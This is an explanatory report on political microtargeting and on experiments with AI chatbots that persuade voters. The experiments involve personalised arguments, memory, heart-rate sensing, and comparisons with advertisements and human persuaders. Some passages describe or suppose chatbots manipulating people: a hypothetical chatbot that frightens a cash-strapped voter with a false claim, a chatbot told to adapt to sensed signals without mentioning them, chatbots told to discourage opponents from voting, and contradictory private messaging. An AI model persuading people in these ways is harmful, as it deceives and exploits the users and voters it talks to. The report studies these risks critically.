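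Picking the video by one attribute, such as party, was up to 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best single video. Using up to four attributes, which could include age, ideology and moral values, added no further benefit. One likely reason is that each extra attribute divides the test audience into smaller groups. Two parties, four age bands and three ideologies make 24 groups, so 23,000 people would leave an average of fewer than 1,000 in each, spread over two policies and many videos. With so little data on each video, the model would often pick the wrong one.

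This result weakens the case for psychographic profiling, because American campaigns can often get a voter's party, or a decent guess at it, from ordinary voter files. They would not need Facebook data to get most of the advantage. The advantage also varied considerably between the two policies and was smaller in a further experiment on a less common kind of campaign. LSE's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) reports that even finer targeting of messages about climate policy was not "a uniquely powerful persuasion weapon".

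A 70% gain is also smaller in absolute terms when an advertisement has little effect to begin with. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign while it was under way. In 59 experiments over 29 weeks, they showed 34,000 Americans either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error about as large, so the true effect could be zero.

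Coppock and colleagues also looked for groups in which advertisements worked much better, and found few. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, as did people inside and outside the battleground states. The researchers conclude that campaigns should think carefully before paying for expensive targeting.

This can be compatible with Tappin's result, even though targeting can only help if people respond differently, because the differences that Coppock and colleagues call small are small in absolute terms. They estimate that the true effects of different advertisements on different groups had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, three times the average effect. A campaign that could find the best combinations of advertisement and group might multiply its effect several times and still move opinion by only a fraction of a point. The largest positive estimate in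 any week was 0.43 points, and some of that was probably luck. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects eight figures in the paper, but the corrections don't change its conclusions.

Finding the best match between advertisement and audience is also hard. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns had run on 617 of their own advertisements, with over 500,000 respondents. They found that theories of what makes an advertisement persuasive were poor at predicting which ones would work. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, suspects that young, highly political campaign staff mistake what persuades them for what persuades swing voters. If so, a designer's idea of what introverts like may need testing before a campaign relies on it.

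Coppock and colleagues did not measure personality, so their results leave open whether it matters more than party does. A few experiments suggest that personality has some effect. In one, described in Jacobs-Harukawa's *Does Microtargeting Work?* (2021), Zarouali and colleagues used an algorithm to label people introverts or extraverts and found that political advertisements worked better when they fitted the label. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that personality-matched political advertisements kept their persuasive advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

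In Jacobs-Harukawa's own experiment, six days before the 2020 election, about 1,400 people each saw one of five real advertisements against Joe Biden, chosen at random. A model trained on their answers then picked an advertisement for each of about 850 other people, based on their age, race, ideology and similar traits. Among unaligned voters who had not yet voted, the targeted group was 7.1 percentage points less likely to intend to vote for Biden than the group shown randomly chosen advertisements. Jacobs-Harukawa points out that a shift of this size could have changed the result in Arizona, where 35.1% of voters are unaligned and Biden won by 0.3 points.

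One reason for caution is that the effect appeared in a subgroup of 586 people, while neither partisans nor the sample as a whole changed significantly. The targeted group also took the survey after the random group, though on the same day, so people were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Under another standard statistical model, the effect on voting was no longer significant. The Arizona calculation also assumes that the effect lasts until people vote and that Biden's campaign does not win them back with equally well-chosen advertisements. But it does not assume that the advertisements reach everyone. A 7.1-point drop among 35.1% of voters is about 2.5 points of the whole vote, so reaching roughly one unaligned voter in eight would erase a 0.3-point margin. Unaligned voters are also the people a campaign would most want to reach, and a larger study with random assignment could find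 a smaller version of the same effect.

### Cambridge Analytica's likely effect

Kosinski thinks psychological targeting is an effective tool of propaganda, and has warned about it for years. Cambridge Analytica had some advantages over Matz and colleagues. It often had many likes for each person rather than one, and it could link those likes to voter records. But the ICO thought its predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data, which was nearly everyone. As Rand points out, a company selling products learns who bought them and can keep improving its targeting, whereas a political campaign rarely finds out whose mind it changed.

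A rough calculation shows how much the estimated effect depends on the assumptions. Suppose the company used personality scores to choose one advertisement for each of 10 million voters, and that an advertisement normally shifts 0.7% of votes, the average from the 2016 experiments. That would be 70,000 votes, but most of them would have come from the advertising itself rather than the matching. If matching improved the effect by 11%, as in the cosmetics campaign, it would add 7,700 votes nationally. If it improved the effect by 70%, it would add 49,000. If the campaign would otherwise have targeted by party, and personality scores didn't improve on that, matching would add none. The personality scores probably had a small effect on the election, and may have had no effect.

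Repeated advertising could raise these numbers. Coppock and colleagues measured the effect of one more advertisement on people already living through a presidential campaign, and they acknowledge that many small effects might add up. A pollster quoted in Aggarwal et al. (2023) compared this sort of test to feeding one group a single potato chip and then looking for a difference. But Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share in targeted precincts in a field experiment with online advertisements that people saw more than 1.1 million times.

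These studies provide much less evidence about efforts to discourage people from voting, which the Trump campaign's "Deterrence" category may have involved. Jacobs-Harukawa found no significant change in whether people intended to vote, but the advertisements in that experiment attacked Biden and did not try to discourage voting.

Nobody can make the rough calculation precise. The ICO could not establish which advertisements, if any, drew on Kogan's scores, so even the figure of 10 million is invented. Ballots are secret, and, as The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* puts it, "You can't run two campaigns" and use one as a control.

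## How a chatbot could adapt its arguments to one person during a conversation

Cambridge Analytica scored voters before choosing advertisements for them, and voters had no way to correct a wrong score. A chatbot can learn something about a person during a conversation, choose an argument to fit, and use each reply to revise both its assumptions about the person and its next argument.

A chatbot can adapt its arguments to one person without special software. Each time the user sends a message, the chatbot's software normally gives the model the whole conversation so far, along with the system prompt and any stored facts about the user. The model stays the same during the conversation, but the text it works from gets longer. If the system prompt tells the model to argue for a policy, the model can fit its next argument to anything in that text, even if nobody told it to adapt.

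### The same tax argued to two residents

Suppose the tram town is voting on a tax of £60 a year to pay for the tram, and an operator has instructed a chatbot to argue for the tax. Two residents, Denise and Graham, ask the chatbot about it.

| Resident's message | What the chatbot could learn | How its argument changes |
|---|---|---|
| Denise asks if the tax is worth it, and mentions that her hospital shifts end at 2 a.m. | She works nights and may struggle to get home | It starts with late-night trams |
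| Denise replies that she drives, and that her problem is parking | The first guess was wrong | It drops late trams and argues that fewer commuters would need the hospital car park |
| Denise finds this reasonable, but £60 is a lot for her at the moment | She partly agrees and is short of money | It explains that she could pay monthly |
| Graham asks what the tax would cost a small shop | He probably runs one | It gives the cost, then a forecast of extra customers |
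| Graham replies that the council's last forecast was badly wrong | He distrusts official forecasts | It switches to sales figures from a town that already has a tram |
| Graham asks what happens if the building work closes his street | He fears losing trade | It describes the compensation for shops |

The chatbot guessed wrong about Denise, but she corrected it in one sentence. An advertisement about late-night trams would have failed, and the campaign would probably never have known why.

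If everything a chatbot tells voters is true, adapting its arguments to each of them is much like what a well-informed canvasser does. But if the chatbot learns that a voter named Denise is short of money, it could also falsely warn her that bus fares will double if a proposed tax fails.

### Where the personal data could come from

People tell chatbots a lot about themselves without being asked. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and used a language model to label 1.24 million of their messages. About a third contained personal information, most often about work, education, habits or mood. Only 1.5% of those, or roughly one message in 200 overall, revealed political views. A chatbot arguing about politics would therefore often have to ask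 for the user's views or guess them.

Zaman and Garimella also removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age or gender, and had the model infer these facts from the remaining messages. They scored its guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model applies a label wrongly or misses people whom the label fits. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23, respectively.

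The model relied heavily on stereotypes. For example, it treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and it identified only half of the women as women. It put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. A chatbot that adapted its arguments to these guesses would often adapt them to the wrong gender or age.

Short texts reveal less about their writers. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Anthropic's Claude guessed people's race from their posts with 79% accuracy, the same accuracy as answering "White" every time.

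*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could tell Republicans from Democrats using posts that were not about politics. With one person's comments from a single Reddit forum, it scored 0.61, where random guessing would score 0.5. Combining its most confident guesses across each person's forums raised the score to 0.80. The researchers had picked people whose comments were popular in partisan forums, and such people's politics may be unusually easy to spot. On a debating site where users had stated their party, the same method scored 0.69.

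In the earlier example of commuters and drivers, targeting helped only if the campaign guessed right more than 75% of the time. With equal numbers on each side, an F1 score of 0.80 means roughly 80% accuracy, so the combined Reddit guesses would be accurate enough, but a guess from one forum would not. GPT-4o also rated its own confidence, and its confident guesses were much more accurate. A chatbot could act on its confident guesses and ask a question when it was unsure, which a fixed advertisement can't do.

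Personality seems harder to infer from text. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of predicting personality from transcripts of interviews in which 518 adults talked for about 15 minutes about their daily lives and their good and bad experiences. Every correlation between the predictions and people's questionnaire scores was below 0.26, which means the predictions accounted for less than 7% of the differences in those scores.

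Newer systems might do better, since Zhu and colleagues used fairly small models and a very short questionnaire. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, a press release from November 2026, reports that chatbots can identify personality traits in texts, but the study it describes used self-descriptions, which probably reveal more than ordinary conversation does. A chatbot could also steer the conversation towards subjects that reveal personality. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) proposes this as an alternative to questionnaires, with the chatbot asking follow-up questions when an answer is ambiguous.

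#### Memory and connected accounts

Many assistants now keep information between conversations, so a chatbot can adapt its arguments to a person using information stored from earlier ones. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries in ChatGPT's memory about 65 people, who had obtained their data under EU privacy law and donated it. Only 4% of the entries followed a request to remember something, while 28% contained personal data as EU law defines it and 52% described things such as the person's feelings, desires or beliefs. One entry recorded that a user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". That information could help a careers adviser reassure the user, but a company selling expensive courses could also use it to frighten them.

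Most memory entries were faithful to what people had written, but about 9% had weak or no support in their messages. When someone asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that they liked Nirvana. That guess is fairly safe for recommending music, but a similar one could do more harm if someone asked for arguments like those of a particular politician. These figures describe an older version of the feature. OpenAI introduced a more advanced memory system in January 2026, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026).

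Users have some control over what a chatbot remembers about them. *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Google's assistant, Gemini, now lets some users view and edit its memories. OpenAI warns that turning memory off does not delete past chats, and that ChatGPT may form new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a tool Google launched in March 2026 for importing what another company's assistant has stored.

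Connected accounts could tell a chatbot things that a person would not think to mention. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced that users could let Gemini draw on their Gmail, photos, YouTube and searches. Google also lists Calendar, Drive, Maps and Shopping as sources, and is introducing an option to turn personalisation off for a single chat. Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search* (2026) reports that Google updated its privacy policy in October 2026 to say that it could use information shared in this way to personalise advertisements. This lets Google target advertisements better, but it is not evidence that Gemini has used anyone's email to argue for anything.

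An operator could also buy consumer records, as Cambridge Analytica did, and put them into a chatbot's prompt. The operator would first have to identify the user, which is easy if they log in with an email address but hard if they visit anonymously. This seems technically simple, but researchers have not documented anyone doing it. A voice chatbot could also change its argument when it detects hesitation, but researchers have not documented that either.

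### Five days with a personalised chatbot

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied what happens when a chatbot keeps using what it has learned about someone. In this Google DeepMind experiment, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. In the memory group, the chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier conversations. In the survey group, it received a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in beforehand. In the control group, it received no personal information and started fresh each day.

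People in the memory and survey groups noticed that the chatbot was tailoring its replies, but they felt no closer to it than the control group did and did not rate their conversations as more intimate. In a test of over-reliance, they accepted no more of its impossible suggestions than the control group did. Closeness grew about equally in every group over the five days.

On the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 SD in the memory group and 0.41 SD in the survey group. (Akbulut and colleagues calculate SDs from the variation their statistical model leaves unexplained, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from other studies.) The memory group's chatbot had no stored personal data yet, so such data cannot explain that group's result. But the chatbot had been instructed on how to personalise, and those instructions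 may have made it sound presumptuous. By the fifth day, the survey group's gap had shrunk by about half.

Over the five days, the number of personal details people shared rose by about 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group. If this difference is a real effect, memory could create a feedback loop in which people tell more to a chatbot that remembers, which gives it more to remember. The evidence for this is weak. The difference adds up to only about 0.4 details per conversation by the fifth day, and it comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers did not correct for the number of outcomes they examined.

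The chatbot in this study gave advice and did not try to persuade people of a position. It was also instructed to use what people had stated and not to speculate further. The results therefore provide little evidence about a chatbot that infers someone's politics from their writing, or reads their email, to persuade them.

### A chatbot that adapts to heart rate

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, came closer to testing the full process of adapting arguments to a person during a conversation. They had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset and hold four spoken conversations, each lasting 6 to 8 minutes, with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. The headset measured heart rate and pupil size throughout.

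In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received a measure of how much these signals had varied since its last message. It also received instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone, and adapt its reply without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it received neither the measure nor the instructions. Participants learned only halfway through the session that the chatbot could use the signals.

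During the first half, people rated the adaptive chatbot more persuasive, at 3.75 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.33 for the ordinary one. Across all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the adaptive chatbot's position (95% interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved towards it in 25 of 47 adaptive conversations and 12 of 46 ordinary ones.

With the adaptive instructions, the chatbot may just have become more assertive, rather than reading people's bodies to find the right words. About 68% of its replies in a typical conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% without the instructions. Greater assertiveness could have worked equally well without any sensors.

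A preliminary test suggests that physiological signals, such as heart rate, can change what a chatbot writes. Judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in nearly all replies when the model had both the signals and an instruction to use them, but in only 15% when it had the instruction alone. The chatbot may still have misinterpreted the signals, since a racing heart can mean anger, interest or discomfort from wearing a headset. A future experiment could give the chatbot another participant's signals with the same instructions. If it were just as persuasive, its persuasiveness would not come from reading the individual.

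After the researchers told participants about the sensing, the adaptive chatbot's advantage in the ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but there was no clear sign that its advantage in changing opinions was affected. The disclosure always came halfway through, so the ratings advantage may have shrunk because people were more tired or more used to the chatbot by then. The study had only 24 participants and is best treated as a reason to run a larger one.

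### Compared with scoring voters and sending advertisements

| Step | Scoring and fixed advertisements | Adaptive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Learn about the person | Before contact, from likes, voter files and bought data | During the conversation, plus any stored or connected data |
| Choose an argument | Pick one of a few advertisements for a group | Write a new reply for one person |
| Read the response | Clicks or purchases, but rarely votes | A written or spoken reply to each message |
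| Revise | In the next round of advertising | In the next message |

A chatbot can cost more per person than an advertisement. In the cosmetics campaign, the matching advertisements for introverts cost about an eighth of a penny per woman reached. If a chatbot conversation cost 2 pence to run (an invented figure), it would cost 16 times as much. A chatbot saves money on writing and testing messages. An advertiser has to prepare each new version, so it makes sense to group people together, whereas a chatbot can write a version for Denise alone at no extra cost. But Denise has to be willing to talk to the chatbot, while an advertisement can reach her when she is reading something else.

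The chatbot also gets much faster feedback, although people's replies can be misleading. In *Words or Deeds?* (2026), people playing games with an AI agent sometimes told it what they were going to do. They did what they said in 470 rounds and something else in 176. Games may encourage bluffing, but politeness can mislead too. Denise might call an argument reasonable just to end the conversation. An operator who counted every such reply as a success could end up with a chatbot that is better at getting people to agree than at changing their votes. The same problem arises if a developer trains a model on which of its messages seem to persuade people.

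Private conversations make it easier to tell people contradictory things. A chatbot could tell one user that businesses will pay most of a tax, and tell another that households will. A campaign could try this with two advertisements, but each would reach many people, and a journalist would need only one copy of each to expose the contradiction. To notice the chatbot's contradiction, the two users would have to compare their conversations.

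Tracing what happened could still be easier than it was with Cambridge Analytica. A chatbot's operator could keep the system prompt, the stored memories and every message, and Wei and colleagues recommend logging which signals the model received and when. These records would show whether the operator had given the model Denise's income or told it to frighten her, though they would not fully explain why the model chose a particular sentence. The operator would have to have kept the records, and investigators would need the power to demand them. Users can supply some of the evidence, as the people who donated their ChatGPT histories did, but their copies may not include the operator's instructions.

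## Experiments comparing AI conversation with written messages and advertisements

A chatbot can answer each person's objections, so it might persuade better than a fixed text, but it needs several minutes of that person's time. In the largest experiment to compare the two, talking to an AI changed opinions about one and a half times as much as reading a short message by the same AI. The evidence that conversation also persuades better than advertisements is weaker, because it comes mainly from comparing separate studies.

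### Conversation against a 200-word text

Hackenburg and colleagues published *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* in the journal Science in December 2025. They ran three survey experiments with UK adults, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues, and collected 76,977 responses. (The paper originally called these participants. A correction in February 2026 changed the word to responses, so fewer people than that took part.)

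Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with several statements about an issue. A model then argued for one side, using one of eight randomly chosen strategies, such as telling stories or supplying facts. Participants could leave after two turns and still receive their fixed payment, or continue for up to ten. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes, so most people seem to have been willing to argue with the chatbot. Participants then rated the statements again.

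In two of the experiments, some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by the model. A message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points compared with the control group, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it by a further 2.94 points. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.60. The paper gives these gains as 41% and 52%. (The second figure matches the points, but 2.94 is 48% of 6.1, so the first may be a little low.)

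This is a good comparison because participants were randomly assigned to talk or read, and both groups answered the same questions about the same kinds of issues. But the conversations were much longer. Most people can read 200 words in about a minute, so the chatbot had perhaps nine times as long to persuade people.

Some of conversation's advantage could therefore come from supplying more information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) attributes AI's advantage over human persuaders to how much information it can deliver quickly. In the 2025 experiments, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, GPT-4o would have needed about ten extra claims to gain 2.94 points, but the average conversation across all the models contained only 5.6 claims in total. GPT-4o may have made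 more claims than average, but their number probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The rest might come from answering people's objections or getting them to think about the issue for longer.

An experiment could separate these explanations by having some participants read a transcript of somebody else's conversation. They would get as much information as the person who had the conversation, but none of the replies would respond to them. If they changed their minds just as much, a long leaflet might work as well as a chatbot.

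A campaign would also care about how many people each medium reaches. Suppose 100 residents of the tram town would talk to a chatbot for nine minutes, while 150 would read a 200-word leaflet. If the GPT-4o results held, the conversations would move opinion by a total of 100 × 9.04 = 904 points and the leaflet by 150 × 6.1 = 915. The leaflet would have a slightly larger total effect, even though a conversation persuades each person more.

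### An experiment that found no gain from conversation

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that conversation was no more persuasive than a single message. In May 2024 they had GPT-4 argue with Americans about immigration in one experiment, and about political and social views in the classroom in another. Anyone who started with an opinion received arguments against it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of these treatments:

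- a generic persuasive message
- a message tailored to the participant's background and views
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 asked questions to help participants find their own reasons to change their minds

The control groups read or chatted about board games. The two kinds of message and the direct conversation had similar effects on participants' opinions and on their willingness to vote for a candidate who held the position GPT-4 had argued for. The motivational interview was often the least persuasive. GPT-4 had instructions not to introduce new arguments in these interviews, so their weak results fit the idea that conversation persuades partly by supplying information.

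| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Argyle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | UK adults | 3,681 US adults in two experiments, a little over 300 per group in each |
| Models compared with a message | GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | GPT-4 |
| Subjects | Hundreds of political issues | Immigration and classroom politics |
| Length of conversation | 2 to 10 turns, about 9 minutes on average | 6 turns, a few minutes at most |
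| Effect of a written message | 6.1 and 6.9 points | Roughly 2.5 to 4 points |
| Extra effect of conversation | 2.94 and 3.60 points | None detected |

These results conflict less than they seem to. If conversation is 41% to 52% more persuasive than a message, it would add only 1.2 to 1.6 points when the message moves opinion by 3 points. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that they might have missed differences of 1 to 1.5 points, but they would probably have detected an effect if conversation always added about 3 points.

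The instructions to GPT-4 also differed. It took the role of an expert in persuasion for both the written messages and the direct conversations, but in the conversations it was also instructed to imitate how ordinary citizens try to persuade each other, which could have made the conversations less persuasive. GPT-4 is also older than the models that Hackenburg and colleagues compared with a message, and its conversations were shorter.

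Hackenburg and colleagues' result deserves more weight because their project was much larger and they found similar gains with two models. They write that it "conclusively" shows conversation to be more persuasive than a static AI-written message. That seems fair for 200-word messages, but they did not test conversation against a long article or a video. Argyle and colleagues' result suggests that letting people reply is not enough to make a message much more persuasive.

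### Chatbots that argued for election candidates

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025) tested chatbots during election campaigns. Between August and November 2024, 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers randomly chose the candidate and whether the chatbot would focus on policy or personal qualities. They told it to be respectful, stick to facts, encourage its candidate's supporters to vote, and discourage the other side's supporters from voting.

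Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot and rated their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that conversations increased support for the chatbot's candidate by around 2 to 3 points. Conversations about policy had more effect than those about personal qualities. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the largest US shift was among likely Trump voters, who moved 3.9 points towards Harris after roughly six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot.

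People who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved further than people who supported that candidate, perhaps partly because supporters had less room to move. A Trump supporter at 98 out of 100 can move up by only two points, but can move a long way towards Harris.

The effects were larger in experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). They were also larger in Massachusetts, where 501 people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs and the shifts ranged from about 10 to 23 points depending on the group. Some of these groups were small, and one analysis covered only 99 people, all strong opponents of the measure. About a third of the effect in the presidential experiment remained after a month.

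Lin and colleagues suggest that the chatbots had less effect in the US presidential race because Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris. Few people in Massachusetts would have heard as many arguments about psychedelics. A referee for Nature suggested another explanation, that persuasion may work differently in two-party and multi-party systems. A Canadian or Polish voter may be able to switch to a fairly similar party, whereas an American who gives up on Trump has few similar alternatives.

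An average shift of 3.9 points could matter in a close race, but the average doesn't show how many people changed sides. The referee who raised the point about party systems also asked Lin and colleagues to look separately at people who crossed the midpoint, because they are the most likely to have changed their vote.

#### Accuracy on each side

Lin and colleagues checked the chatbots' claims using a separate AI system and a politically balanced group of people. Most claims were accurate, but those for Trump were less accurate than those for Harris. Across countries and models, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts.

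This could mean that the models had learned fewer accurate arguments for the right, or that they handled those arguments badly. Some of the difference might also come from how the claims were checked, since one like "Trump managed the pandemic well" is hard to score as true or false. But the chatbots' persuasiveness does not seem to have come from the false claims. One referee noted that accuracy did not correlate with persuasive success, and in these experiments the less accurate side did not persuade more people.

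Another referee thought readers might find the results mildly reassuring, because the chatbots were polite and fairly accurate compared with cable television or social media. However, the researchers wrote the chatbots' instructions with accuracy in mind, and a campaign might not.

### Whether a chatbot beats an advertisement

Vargiu and Nai, who also refereed the paper, describe the US effect as larger than that of the average political advertisement. In the experiments from the 2016 campaign, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The scale spans four points, so this equals 1.25 points out of 100. By this rough comparison, a conversation that moves people by 2 to 3 points would be about twice as effective.

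The 3.9-point figure, which would make the chatbot look three times as effective, covers only people who favoured the other candidate, while the figure for advertisements covers everyone. The conversations also took about six minutes and many political advertisements last 30 seconds, so the advertisements may well have had a larger effect per minute of a voter's attention.

Another difference is that the advertising experiments measured opinion of one candidate, whereas Lin and colleagues measured preference between two. If a chatbot slightly raises someone's opinion of Harris and slightly lowers their opinion of Trump, both changes shift the measured preference toward Harris.

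Any difference between two studies could explain why their results differ. For example, chatbots appeared at least eight times as persuasive in Lin and colleagues' Massachusetts conversations as the 2016 advertisements were. Most of that advantage seems to come from the subject rather than the medium, because similar conversations about Harris and Trump moved people by only 2 to 3 points.

A fairer test would recruit voters in the same week and randomly assign them to spend six minutes on a candidate's advertisements, a conversation about the candidate, or something unrelated. Everyone would then answer the same questions. A difference between the groups would be much better evidence about the effect of the medium.

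Even the result of this test would depend on the particular advertisements and chatbot. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared five ways of promoting sponsored books, with 2,012 participants. The share who picked a sponsored book ranged from 22.4%, close to the 20% expected by chance, to 61.1%. Since the way a product is promoted can matter this much, a good advertisement could easily beat a badly designed chatbot.

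Survey experiments may also favour chatbots. One referee pointed out that people who sign up for a survey and then spend several minutes talking to an AI may be unusually open to its arguments. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would occur in real campaigns. Knowing this might have made participants more resistant to the arguments or more attentive to them.

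The same referee asked Lin and colleagues to soften their claim that conversation was "meaningfully more persuasive than traditional ads". The request seems right, because their results make it likely that a six-minute conversation moves a willing participant more than one advertisement does, but they do not make it likely that a campaign would win more votes by moving its advertising budget to chatbots. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both papers, calls AI "effectively—although not extraordinarily—persuasive".

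### Conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories

Much of the interest in AI persuasion began with a more hopeful use, reducing belief in conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average.

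Conversation seems particularly suitable for responding to a person's own reasons for a belief. One person may believe that the moon landings were fake because of the shadows in the photographs, and another because the flag appears to wave. An article about shadows would do little to persuade the second person, whereas a chatbot can ask why they believe it and then talk about the flag.

In November 2026, the AI Trials Observatory estimated the pooled effect of such conversations at 0.45 SD. This is somewhat larger than the 0.36 SD that Velez and colleagues found for one conversation about basic income, though people's answers may vary more on one subject than on the other. Lin and colleagues note that the effects on conspiracy beliefs are similar in size to those in their Canadian, Polish and Massachusetts experiments, and about ten times those in the US presidential race.

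However, Costello and colleagues' control group talked with the AI about an unrelated subject, so the experiment shows that the conversations worked, but not that they worked better than a well-written article would have. The chatbot was also arguing for the side with far better evidence. It might be much less persuasive when arguing for a conspiracy theory, or about a policy on which informed people disagree.

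### Spoken conversation

An AI might be more persuasive when people can hear it, as they can with voice assistants. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied spoken conversations with 616 people in the UK. Participants rated feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far), before and after talking with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. They could interrupt it, as in a phone call. The control group recorded a short statement of their own views instead.

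The researchers did not tell GPT-4o to persuade anyone. In one group they told it to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, in another that it had gone too far, and in a third they gave it no position. Compared with the control group, opinions shifted as follows:

| GPT-4o's position | Shift on the 11-point scale |
|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 points towards "not far enough" |
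| Feminism has gone too far | 0.38 points towards "too far" |
| None assigned | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" |

The last row suggests that a chatbot can move opinion even when its operator has not chosen a side. GPT-4o also seemed to argue better for the side it leaned towards. It engaged with the reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed when it defended "not far enough", but only about 25% when it defended "too far", where it more often hedged or changed the subject. Frantzi and colleagues point out that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for "too far", so the difference may reflect the topic as much as the model. Participants rated the two sides as about equally persuasive, which suggests that people are poor at noticing how much a conversation has influenced them.

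The largest shift equals about 10 points out of 100, similar to the effect of typing to GPT-4o in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. But this doesn't show that speech and text are equally persuasive, because the studies used different topics, questions and instructions. Frantzi and colleagues had no group that typed to the chatbot, so their experiment can't show whether its voice made any difference. GPT-4o is no longer in service, and newer voice systems may sound more natural or argue better.

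## Experiments comparing AI with human persuaders

Campaigns already use people who can answer a voter's objections, such as canvassers and phone volunteers. Until 2025, experiments mostly found AI about as persuasive as humans. A much larger project in 2026 found AI clearly more persuasive, even than champion debaters and professional fundraisers, when everyone had to type. AI's advantage seems to come mainly from writing much more text, much faster.

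### Rough parity in the earlier studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Results varied between studies by more than chance would explain, so AI may have been more persuasive in some settings and less persuasive in others.

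This average is weak evidence about current systems. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which predate GPT-4. In seven comparisons, people read a single text, so the AI could not answer objections. Two measured how persuasive people thought a message was rather than whether it changed their minds. The human persuaders were often weak too. One of the seven studies, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* from Stanford's Department of Sociology, used human messages written by laypeople.

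AI did not clearly beat skilled humans either. *This House Debates AI* reports 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, and 20 experienced debaters. Independent raters judged that the model won 51.2% of the debates, and it ranked sixth out of 21. But the raters were judging the debates, and a debater can win without changing anyone's opinion. There were already some signs of an AI advantage. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans when it had personal data about the other person.

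A chatbot that was only as persuasive as a human would still matter to a campaign, because it would cost much less. At £12 an hour, ten minutes of a canvasser's time costs £2. The same money would pay for 100 chatbot conversations at the 2 pence each assumed earlier.

### Paid laypeople in a quiz

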